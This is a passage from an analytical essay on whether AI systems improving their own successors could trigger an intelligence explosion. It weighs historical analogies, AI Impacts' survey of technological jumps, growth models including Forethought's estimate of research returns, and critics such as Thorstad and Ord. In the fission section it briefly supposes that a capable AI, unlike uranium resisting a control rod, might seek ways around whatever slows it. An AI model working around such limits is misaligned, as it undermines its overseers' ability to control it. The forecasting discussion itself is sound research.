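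Later progress looks smooth or sudden depending on what one measures. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined airspeed records from 1903 to 1976. Only one record, set by a British jet in 1956, was more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, at 19 years. But the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, put the speed of military delivery across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend.

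*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how gradual improvement can produce a sudden jump in a record. The Wrights' first aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the best ocean liners in 1909. It would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. Aircraft then got faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. The first one that could crossed about four times as fast as a liner, and the years of gradual improvement appeared in the record at once.

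An AI could produce a jump of this sort if its work on its own successor were useless until it could finish a whole project without help. Steady growth in the length of the projects it could complete would then have little effect for years, followed by a large one. But AI systems already do useful parts of the research, so much of the benefit is arriving before they can do all of it.

The development of flight lacked the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs. Better aircraft earned money for their makers and helped them get funding, but didn't make their designers better at thinking.

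### Fission and nuclear weapons

A nuclear chain reaction does have strong feedback. Yudkowsky used the Chicago pile of 1942 as a metaphor for self-improvement and described how its builders started it. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile could sustain a reaction once it had 57 layers of uranium. Rods that absorbed neutrons kept it under control while workers finished building it. His team then pulled the last rod out in stages, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. After one more pull of 12 inches, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000-fold.

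Those who expect a fast intelligence explosion take this to show that a system can respond mildly to one change after another and then run away after a change no larger than the others. Extrapolating from the earlier readings would have suggested that the level would settle again. Fermi knew it would not because he understood neutrons. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands the possible ways of thinking nearly as well, so nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI.

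On the slow reading, the research took much longer than the chain reaction itself. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in late 1938. It took four more years to build the pile and another two and a half to test a bomb, even though the United States spent about $23 billion (Grace's figure, in 2018 dollars). Much of that money went on factories to separate uranium and make plutonium. Neutrons multiply very quickly in a chain reaction, but that speed didn't shorten the work of designing the bomb or building the factories.

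AI research also differs from a nuclear pile in other ways. In a steady pile, each neutron leads to about the same number of new neutrons from one moment to the next, while the gain from AI research could rise or fall with every new model. Yudkowsky noted that uranium will not try to push a control rod back out. A capable AI might look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, so bottlenecks could slow it less than they slow a physical process, though it can't remove all of them.

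People also cite the atomic bomb as evidence that technology can advance suddenly. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimated that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper. Tomasik thought nuclear weapons might be the closest example of a single step that transforms a country's position, but suspected that they were an outlier.

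Grace lists several features that may explain the leap. Nuclear weapons used a new energy source that holds far more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives, and they don't work below a critical mass. Governments also spent an unusual amount on them, and by the time scientists understood that they were possible, they were already worth pursuing on a huge scale. Most of these features fit AI poorly. Millions of people have used weaker AI systems, and companies have been spending heavily on them for years, whereas nobody in the 1920s was using weak atomic bombs and gradually improving them.

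### From apes to humans

Human evolution is closer to the subject, because intelligence itself changed. In Yudkowsky's account, people have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, and six times as much prefrontal cortex, but seem to get far more than four times as much out of it. He also argued that the gains didn't become dramatically harder to evolve. The passage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it would have if each step had needed ten times as much selection as the last.

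Rough modern dates support him on this. *Australopithecus* appeared about 4 million years ago, *Homo erectus* about 1.9 million and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so the first transition took about 2.1 million years and the second about 1.6 million. Average brain size grew from roughly 450 cubic centimetres to 900 and then to 1,350. The two increases were about the same size, and the second took slightly less time.

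This is steady progress, without an explosion, but brains had no hand in designing better brains, and Yudkowsky expected an AI that could reinvest its gains to improve faster. He also thought engineers work far faster than natural selection. In a population of 100,000, a single mutation that raises fitness by 3% needs this many generations to spread to everyone:

2 × ln(100,000) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 768

At 25 years a generation, that is about 19,000 years. A programmer can design something with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

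The choice of milestones is a weakness, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he called his comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Biologists may have given *Homo erectus* its own name because it lived long enough ago to look different, so the name doesn't show that it marks an equal step in intelligence. Tomasik also considers human evolution a gradual takeoff, because no child was ever vastly more intelligent than its parents. Two million years is about 80,000 generations, so even a very large change could happen without a noticeable jump in any one generation.

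Another objection is that human progress has come mostly from culture rather than from individual intelligence. People have had roughly modern brains for about 300,000 years, but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Someone who grew up alone would be unlikely to invent even a good bow. Tomasik wrote that "culture is the new genome", because it also develops by slow trial and error. He doubted that a single human-level AI could come up with general relativity by itself any more than a random person could. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's version of the objection, that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in civilisation.

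The objection explains the timing well, since larger brains alone can't explain why so much happened in the last few thousand years. But chimpanzees also learn from each other, and their culture has never built up in the same way, so some change in the brain must have been necessary. For AI, the objection applies more to new knowledge than to existing knowledge. A model can absorb much of what people have written in a few months of training, so it doesn't have to repeat 12,000 years of history. It may still need the same sort of trial and error to add to that knowledge, although many copies could work at once and share the results exactly.

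A further objection is that chimpanzees were under little selection pressure to be good at mathematics or engineering. Natural selection favors traits that help animals leave surviving offspring, and a large brain has serious drawbacks. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, makes birth more dangerous and takes many years to mature. When circumstances began to favor those of our ancestors who learned from each other and made tools, there may have been large, easy gains that earlier selection had left untouched. Paul Christiano made a version of this argument in 2018. AI developers have tested and rewarded useful abilities from the beginning, so they have probably left fewer easy gains of this kind.

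This seems a strong reply to anyone who expects a sudden leap like the one from chimpanzees to people. It's weaker against Yudkowsky's claim about steady returns, because selection continued to favor larger brains for millions of years despite their drawbacks. Neither side can say how much of that selection was for intelligence, so it's hard to use the evolutionary record to estimate the rate of progress in AI research.

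### A survey of sudden jumps

AI Impacts collected many historical cases to avoid arguing from single examples. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for measurements with enough historical data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of messages and the strength of chess programs.

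They measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it contained, less the time that had actually passed. Suppose a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and was at 600 when someone last measured it. If it reaches 800 five years later, the jump is:

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years

A jump of at least ten years counted as substantial and one of at least 100 as large. A researcher also called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

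The researchers found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events:

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
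| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military delivery | 351 for military delivery |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of military delivery | About 500 |
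| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Some of these jumps were less useful than they look. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but ran at a loss for years. The size of its jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to earlier ships. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of one that grows faster than exponentially.

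Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had deliberately looked for technologies with jumps, so Grace says the figure can at best suggest an upper limit on the chance that an ordinary technology will have one. The events aren't fully independent, since four of the ten came from three trends about crossing the Atlantic. Trends in product features, such as ship size, had far more jumps than the others.

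*a prior for technological discontinuities* separately examines 50 technologies, which it treats as a roughly random selection, and finds probable big jumps in 12 of them (24%). It assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the figure to 8%. Both figures depend on quick judgements, but they suggest that large, clear jumps are uncommon, though not extraordinary.

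AI Impacts included two trends from AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though the researchers had just two earlier years of results to compare it with. Neither trend shows what happens when AI systems do the research.

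The survey is also better at detecting jumps than acceleration. If AI progress suddenly became ten times as fast and someone recorded it once a year, the first year would contain ten years of progress at the old rate. That would be a jump of nine years beyond the expected one, too small for AI Impacts to count. An intelligence explosion could therefore be well under way without appearing in the survey as a jump.

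The researchers also noted changes in the rate of progress, which are more relevant. Fifteen of the trends had at least one fairly sharp change of pace, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. After the new superconductor in 1987, for example, record temperatures rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace made this observation quickly and advised checking it before relying on it. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

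### Choosing a good analogy

With so many cases available, people can usually find one that supports what they already believe. Yudkowsky wrote that someone could easily compare AI to the invention of agriculture, the origin of life or the 2012 Mayan calendar panic, and get a different forecast each time. He thought it equally mistaken to count how often each kind of growth had occurred, as if AI's growth curve were drawn at random from past ones. He proposed working out what caused each trend and whether the same causes would apply to AI.

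A good analogy should therefore share a mechanism with AI research, as well as a similarly shaped graph. Klainerman's comparison with the origin of life is a useful test case. Biologists have spent some 70 years trying to produce life from ordinary chemicals. They have made many of the parts, including a synthetic bacterial genome that ran inside an existing cell, but not a cell that sustains itself. Reactions that work separately can interfere with each other when chemists combine them. Klainerman thinks AI improvement may have the same problem, with many automated parts but no process that keeps itself going.

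The warning about combining parts applies to AI, where improvements can also overlap or conflict. But the biologists have to start a process that isn't yet running, while AI companies already have one in which people and AI systems together produce better models. The companies can automate the human tasks one at a time and undo a change if something stops working. This makes automating the whole process look easier than creating life, though a few human tasks may remain very hard to automate.

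The results should also make the inventor better at inventing. Aircraft and bridges hardly do this, but printing did to some extent, because authors could learn from more books. AI Impacts found that the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of the printing press. The acceleration was large and lasting but did not become runaway growth.

Computer chips are a closer match, because engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson pointed out that better computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The design work had become harder at the same time. This is good evidence that feedback can occur without producing an explosion.

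Yudkowsky objected to a similar use of Moore's law by Ray Kurzweil, whose graph continued at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. When Yudkowsky asked why, Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards, since the trend came from engineers whose brains had always run at the same speed. A mind a million times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he saw no reason for it to take the usual 18 months to design the next chip. Economists call this kind of problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that old statistical patterns can break when people change the conditions behind them. Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive about design time but less so about building factories and running experiments.

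Finally, choosing cases by how they turned out biases the evidence. Calculus and flight are famous because they succeeded, and the many research programmes that went nowhere rarely appear in this debate. Human evolution has a deeper selection problem, because only an intelligent species could ask how its intelligence evolved. Many other animals have been evolving for just as long without developing anything like science.

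An experiment could provide better evidence than another analogy. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an AI everything people knew just before a historic breakthrough, and nothing later, to see whether it can make the discovery itself. A committee would choose the breakthrough, and the system would not know which one in advance. If the system succeeded, researchers could record how long it took and how much extra copies helped, which would replace the guesses about λ with a measurement. But they would have to keep every trace of the later discovery out of the data. For calculus, they would also have to train a capable model on the text that survives from before 1665, a tiny fraction of what today's models learn from.

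## From the difficulty of each step to the speed of the whole

Historical cases suggest that feedback sometimes leads to runaway growth and sometimes doesn't, but they aren't enough to estimate a rate for AI research. Researchers try to estimate one with growth models, which compare how much harder each improvement is to find than the last with how much better the improved AI is at finding the next one.

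### Effort and resistance

Bostrom's model is among the simplest. As the philosopher David Thorstad explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), it consists of one fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Software complexity belongs in recalcitrance, the denominator of the fraction, because each gain requires more effort if every change takes longer to trace, test and repair.

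Suppose an AI does all the design work on its successors and supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence. The outcome then depends on what happens to recalcitrance as intelligence rises:

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Growth | First four doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | Reaches infinity after two years | 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months |
| Stays the same | Exponential | 12 months each |
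| Doubles | Linear | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years |
| Quadruples | Slower than linear | 1, 4, 16 and 64 years |

Rising complexity can therefore prevent an explosion without ever stopping progress.

Bostrom's most explosive case assumes that recalcitrance halves. He supposed that, before AI contributes much to its own design, a roughly constant human effort doubles its capacity every 18 months. Once the AI adds its own effort, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures fit a formula in which people supply one unit of effort and the AI adds effort equal to its intelligence, I, which starts at 1:

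growth per month = 0.0385 × I × (1 + I)

Bostrom thought his 18-month doubling time roughly matched Moore's law combined with better software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. He also doubts that intelligence kept pace with hardware. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Both objections seem right, and they remove Bostrom's historical support for falling recalcitrance, but they don't show how recalcitrance will change in AI software.

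### Proportional gains

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is directly about how much each generation improves on the last, so it needs no assumption about recalcitrance. Under the thesis, if one generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next can be at least 10% more intelligent than that generation.

Chalmers considered how this might fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Together, the gains would never exceed about 21%. Intelligence might also have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

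He didn't need the thesis to hold forever. If superintelligence meant a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations of 10% gains would be enough. That would take about four years at one generation a month, but 49 years at one a year. He also didn't need intelligence to be a single quantity. The argument also works for an ability such as programming, if better programmers can build better programmers, though an explosion in programming ability would matter only as far as it improved other abilities.

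Chalmers cited Alan Turing as evidence. Turing's design ability seemed to him only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. One example can't support a claim about 49 generations, so the thesis remains an assumption, although a shorter run of proportional gains is easier to believe.

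### Why people haven't already caused an explosion

Tomasik raised a different objection. People already understand the source code of AI systems and work hard to improve them. He argued that it should be easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than something as intelligent as you, so progress should be explosive now and slow down once AI systems have only themselves to work from. He compared today's AI to a company that is catching up with the market leader and can copy designs the leader had to invent.

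He set out the usual case for an explosion as two equations, where I is the intelligence of AI systems and t is time:

people do the research: dI/dt = c

AI systems do the research: dI/dt = kI

The first gives linear growth because human ability, c, stays the same. The second gives exponential growth because the researchers improve. Tomasik pointed out that the constants matter as much as the shape of the curve. Suppose AI has reached a level of 100 and people raise it by 10 points a year. If AI systems took over and improved themselves by 5% a year, they would gain about 5 points in the first year and take about 14 years to reach the old pace of 10 points a year.

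But a company would add slower AI systems to its research staff rather than replace people with them, so progress would be at least as fast as before. Tomasik's comparison also leaves out the main difference between the equations, which is that improving an AI adds to later research effort only when the AI's own work counts as part of that effort. People who improve an AI that can't do research don't become better researchers by doing so, however far below them the AI is.

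The more important reply, which Tomasik largely accepted, is that AI systems can do far more work by running faster and being copied, even if each step is just as hard. He guessed that AI research would go at least ten times faster with 10 to 50 times as much funding, and he expected that digital minds would eventually outnumber people. He still doubted that this would give one project a lasting lead, because any wealthy group close behind could also run many copies.

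So the objection works against the claim that self-improvement is easy simply because the AI is working on itself. It is a much weaker argument against an intelligence explosion caused by a sudden increase in research labour.

### When difficulty grows with the square of intelligence

The writer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises much faster than the intelligence of the result. If it rises with the square, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He didn't spell out the calculation, but the figure follows if the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2, and a designer can solve problems of difficulty equal to its own intelligence. The successor's intelligence is then √2, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. The next generation's would be 1.19, and later ones would fall back towards the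 original team's level of 1.

The essayist Gwern, who quotes Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answered that an AI would never have to accept a worse successor, since it could copy itself. The calculation also conflicts with its own starting point, because by the same rule a team of intelligence 1 could only have built an AI of intelligence 1, not the AI of intelligence 2.

Naam's later version is more sensible. A designer of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, and difficulty still rises with the square. If each generation has the same working time and starts from nothing, this gives:

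next intelligence = √(4 × current intelligence)

Intelligence then goes from 1 to 2, 2.83 and 3.36, and levels off at 4. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. But AI developers keep the old training code and add to it. If each generation only has to do the extra work needed to go beyond the last, intelligence rises from 2 to 3.46, 5.08 and 6.80, and eventually gains about 2 points every generation, so it keeps growing but doesn't explode.

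Gwern's other main reply was that Naam had assumed a fixed amount of computing. If each doubling of intelligence needs more computing than the last, an AI can look for more computers. This is true, but getting them takes time, and if the process has to wait for new data centres, it is no longer a fast software explosion.

Naam supported the squared difficulty partly with evidence from computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods take about four times as long when a problem doubles in size. Gwern replied that such results concern particular ways of solving a problem. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Finding an exact solution can take impractically long in the worst case, but a program has found a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. An AI that designs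 its successor doesn't need a perfect design either, so the worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to how long the work would take. The work could still be hard, and Gwern offered no measurement to replace Naam's square.

### Logarithmic returns

In a 2018 post on Princeton's CITP Blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten took an even less favourable case from chess. Chess programs gained Elo points at a nearly constant rate for more than 30 years, while the computing power they ran on and the efficiency of their algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like this, each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its design ability. Felten wrote this as:

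rate of change in intelligence ∝ log(intelligence)

Intelligence at time T then grows roughly like T × log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. A machine with an intelligence of a million would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand. Felten thought such diminishing returns were very plausible for machine design, though he acknowledged that nobody could be sure.

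The mathematics is correct, but what the chess evidence shows depends on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a 100-point advantage means an expected score of 64%, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Ord points out that the same chess record therefore looks exponential when measured by those odds. Neither scale measures how much faster a better program could design the next one, because chess programs don't design chess programs.

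A small gain on one scale can also be decisive on another. Gwern compared Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 rating of a leading chess program in 2016. Those ratings give the program an expected score of about 94% in a single game against Carlsen and about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. A useful growth model has to measure improvement by its effect on research, which Elo ratings don't capture.

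### Returns to research

The parameter r does this by measuring how many times the level of software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought counts an improvement as one doubling of software if it is as useful for research as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers. This puts faster models and more intelligent ones on the same scale, although converting a gain in intelligence into a number of copies takes some guesswork.

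Suppose AI systems do all the research and software has just doubled. Two things have changed. Research effort now arrives twice as fast, because there are effectively twice as many researchers. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, because cumulative effort has to grow by that factor for every doubling. Dividing one by the other gives:

time for the next doubling = time for the last × 2^(1/r − 1)

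If r is 1, the two changes cancel and every doubling takes the same time. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Naam's squared difficulty, with each generation building on the last, gives an r of 0.5, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Bostrom's falling recalcitrance amounts to an infinite r, because every doubling takes the same effort.

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. The stepping-on-toes effect and the need to share computers prevent this. Forethought therefore adds a second parameter, p, the number of times the pace of research doubles when the amount of research labour doubles:

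time for the next doubling = time for the last × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Its median value for p is 0.3, which means that doubling the labour raises the pace by only 23%. A low p makes both acceleration and deceleration gentler, but doesn't change which one happens. The table gives the time for five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, at the low, median and high values of r in Forethought's estimate, with r held constant.

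| r | First doubling takes 12 months, p = 1 | First doubling takes 12 months, p = 0.3 | First doubling takes 11 days, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 years | 10 years | 117 days |
| 1.2 | 4 years | 4.7 years | 53 days |
| 3.6 | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 43 days |

Over a short period, the starting speed can matter more than whether progress accelerates. In the first column, five doublings take anywhere from 2.3 years to a lifetime, depending on r, but the range is much narrower with Forethought's own value of p. The last column uses both that value and Forethought's median starting speed. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation of AI research would make progress eight times faster, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. Even at an r of 0.4, where progress slows from the start, five doublings would take less than four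 months.

### How Forethought estimated r

Forethought started with a measurement by Epoch AI for computer vision, the field that trains programs to recognise images. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. Forethought then adjusted this figure to suit a software explosion:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
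| Starting point from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes more capable models possible, which helps research more than extra copies would | 2.8 |
| Better fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger computers, for which new kinds of algorithm may work | 1.7 |
| Developers use up some of the easier gains before research is fully automated | 1.2 |

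The fifth row is based on two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months for a task of fixed difficulty, so Forethought multiplied r by 9/16.

The last step depends on a guess about how far software can improve. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, and that software will already be part of the way there by 2030.

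To allow for error, Forethought divided and multiplied 1.2 by three, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It spread the probability evenly across this range on a logarithmic scale, so the chance that r is above 1 is about 60%.

That 60% is sensitive to the assumptions behind it, because the median is so close to 1. In the second row, for example, Forethought doubled r as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested multiplying it by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If we use 1.7 and keep the other adjustments in proportion, the final estimate is 1.0, on the border between acceleration and deceleration. With 2.5 it is 1.5. The starting figure also comes from image recognition, and research on language models may behave differently.

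Forethought checked the result by ignoring gains in capability and counting only gains in how efficiently a model runs. This gave an r of about 1 to 2, before adjusting for fixed computing power or for easy gains already taken. The check offers some reassurance that the estimate doesn't depend entirely on converting intelligence into copies, but the answer is again close to 1.

### What the estimate implies

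Forethought ran many simulations with different values of r, p, the starting speed and the distance to the limits of software. In about 60% of them, at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent pace happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth did. Since Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power, three years' worth of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

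Much of the one-year result comes from the initial speed-up, which Forethought put anywhere from 2 to 32 times, again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance of a speed-up above six, enough for three years of progress in one year if the pace then stayed constant, is about 60%. The chance of a speed-up above 20, enough for ten years of progress in one, is about 17%. Acceleration in some simulations roughly offsets slowing in others.

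Feedback matters more over shorter periods. If the pace stayed constant after the jump, even a 32-fold jump would produce only about five years of progress in four months. But about 12% of the simulations reached ten years or more in that time, and these most resemble a classic intelligence explosion.

At the median values, progress accelerates only briefly, because r falls as software improves. It starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limits, measured in doublings. Progress then slows, though it may remain much faster than today for a while.

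The limits are very uncertain. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations, and supposes that training the first AI to fully automate AI research will take about 10²⁸. Training could then become roughly 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought thinks it could go well beyond that, partly because the brain has to learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to research. Allowing for uncertainty at each stage, Forethought estimates that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and 10¹⁶ in total. It describes this range as largely guesswork, and the upper figure is far beyond anything developers have achieved.

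### Computing power for experiments

Forethought represents the need for experiments with a standard formula from economics, in which L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments and α is the relative importance of labour:

research input = L^α × C^(1 − α)

With α at 0.5, four times as much labour on the same computers produces only twice as much research input. Forethought considers replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which supplies 900 times as much labour. The extra speed makes progress 5.5 times faster and the extra copies make it another 2.8 times faster, so progress is only about 15 times faster in total.

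Forethought compared this with what AI researchers expected. In one survey, five researchers' answers implied a 10-fold speed-up in software progress when they were asked about the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of speed separately. In interviews for the AI 2027 forecasting project, researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which implies a 21-fold speed-up under the project's assumptions. Forethought chose a lower median of 8-fold, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the improvements.

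These answers are guesses about a situation nobody has experienced. The formula also assumes that more thought can always make up for less computing power. This is true up to a point, because careful researchers choose smaller experiments and catch bugs before they waste a training run. But suppose settling an important question requires training a large model on all of a company's computers for a month. The company can then settle only 12 such questions a year, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. If much of AI research is like this, the initial jump will be far smaller than eightfold, and a high r will make very little difference.

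On the other hand, Forethought assumes computing power stays constant, but companies are still adding to it rapidly. New chips wouldn't arrive fast enough to matter much in an explosion lasting weeks, but over a year or more they would add to the gains from software.

### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion for five reasons. He thinks that the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that physical limits will interfere, and that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

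Thorstad is especially good on the danger of extending a curve. In a famous 1960 model, world population reached infinity in 2026. The model fitted past growth, but growth then slowed, and the population is now about 8 billion. He therefore asks for evidence that AI improvement would keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude, and neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplied it.

Thorstad's argument about ideas is less conclusive. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough, and his own example of computer chips suggests that they may not be. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold in 43 years while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last, which corresponds to an r of around 5. If chips could design their own successors, and each doubling of transistors doubled the design effort, each doubling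 would take about 43% less time than the last. Factories would also limit the pace of real chip progress, but falling research productivity alone doesn't establish his conclusion.

New drugs are a better example for his argument. The number approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. If AI research came to resemble drug development, r could easily be below 1. Forethought accepts that returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, which is partly why it lowers r over time.

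The fifth argument mixes two effects of extra computing power. It may take a huge increase to make one AI slightly more intelligent, but halving the computing power an AI needs immediately allows twice as many copies to work. The extra copies add research labour even if they are no more intelligent. His bottleneck argument applies much better here, since the copies may be waiting for the same experiments.

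Physical limits are a weaker objection to a software explosion because it doesn't require better hardware. They still restrict how far it can go, which is why Forethought's model has a ceiling.

Thorstad and Forethought also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thorstad argues against a long period of accelerating growth that leaves AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Forethought's central case is that AI makes a few years' worth of progress within one year and then slows down. A reader could accept nearly all of Thorstad's argument and still expect this shorter burst of progress.

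### The time each generation takes

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord argues that real feedback comes in steps. An AI may discover a better training method on Monday, but its successor can't use that method until someone has trained it. (His r is an exponent in a growth equation, different from the one above, though both have a threshold at 1.)

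If improvement comes in generations that each take at least a month, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains are, because a year contains at most 12 generations and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. For example, a system might improve by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times as capable after a year. Ord thinks that growth like this, faster than exponential but without a date at which it becomes infinite, is the more realistic kind of explosion.

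Even a generation time that shrinks towards zero leads to infinity only if it shrinks fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they all fit into five years. But if no generation can take less than a month, the process reaches this minimum after 17 generations and about 50 months. After that, it completes 12 generations a year and can't speed up by shortening them further. If each generation were 10% better than the last, capability would then roughly triple every year.

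Ord therefore expects an explosion to have several phases. Growth starts at the pace human researchers can manage. It speeds up as AI systems take over the work and shorten each round, then settles at a much higher rate when the rounds can't get any shorter. Finally, growth tapers off as the AI approaches some limit on its ability.

Forethought also modelled retraining. In one version of its model, developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, halving the length of a run each time the pace of progress doubles. This hardly changed the results. Ord's argument suggests that developers couldn't keep shortening runs for long, because every kind of improvement probably has some minimum duration. Scaffolds are quick to change, but an AI will probably run out of useful changes to its scaffold if the model inside stays the same.

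A minimum generation time wouldn't make an explosion slow by human standards. In Ord's example, AI research goes ten times faster than today and never accelerates again, but society still gets a decade of progress every year.

### What AI companies have measured

By 2026, AI companies had begun publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify the work. The company did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

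These findings are consistent with each other. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, then by Amdahl's law the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration could come late in the process of automation. But this assumes Anthropic's percentage is a share of research time, which it may not be, and the last 10% may contain the judgements and experiments that are hardest to automate.

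OpenAI's reports are similarly mixed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

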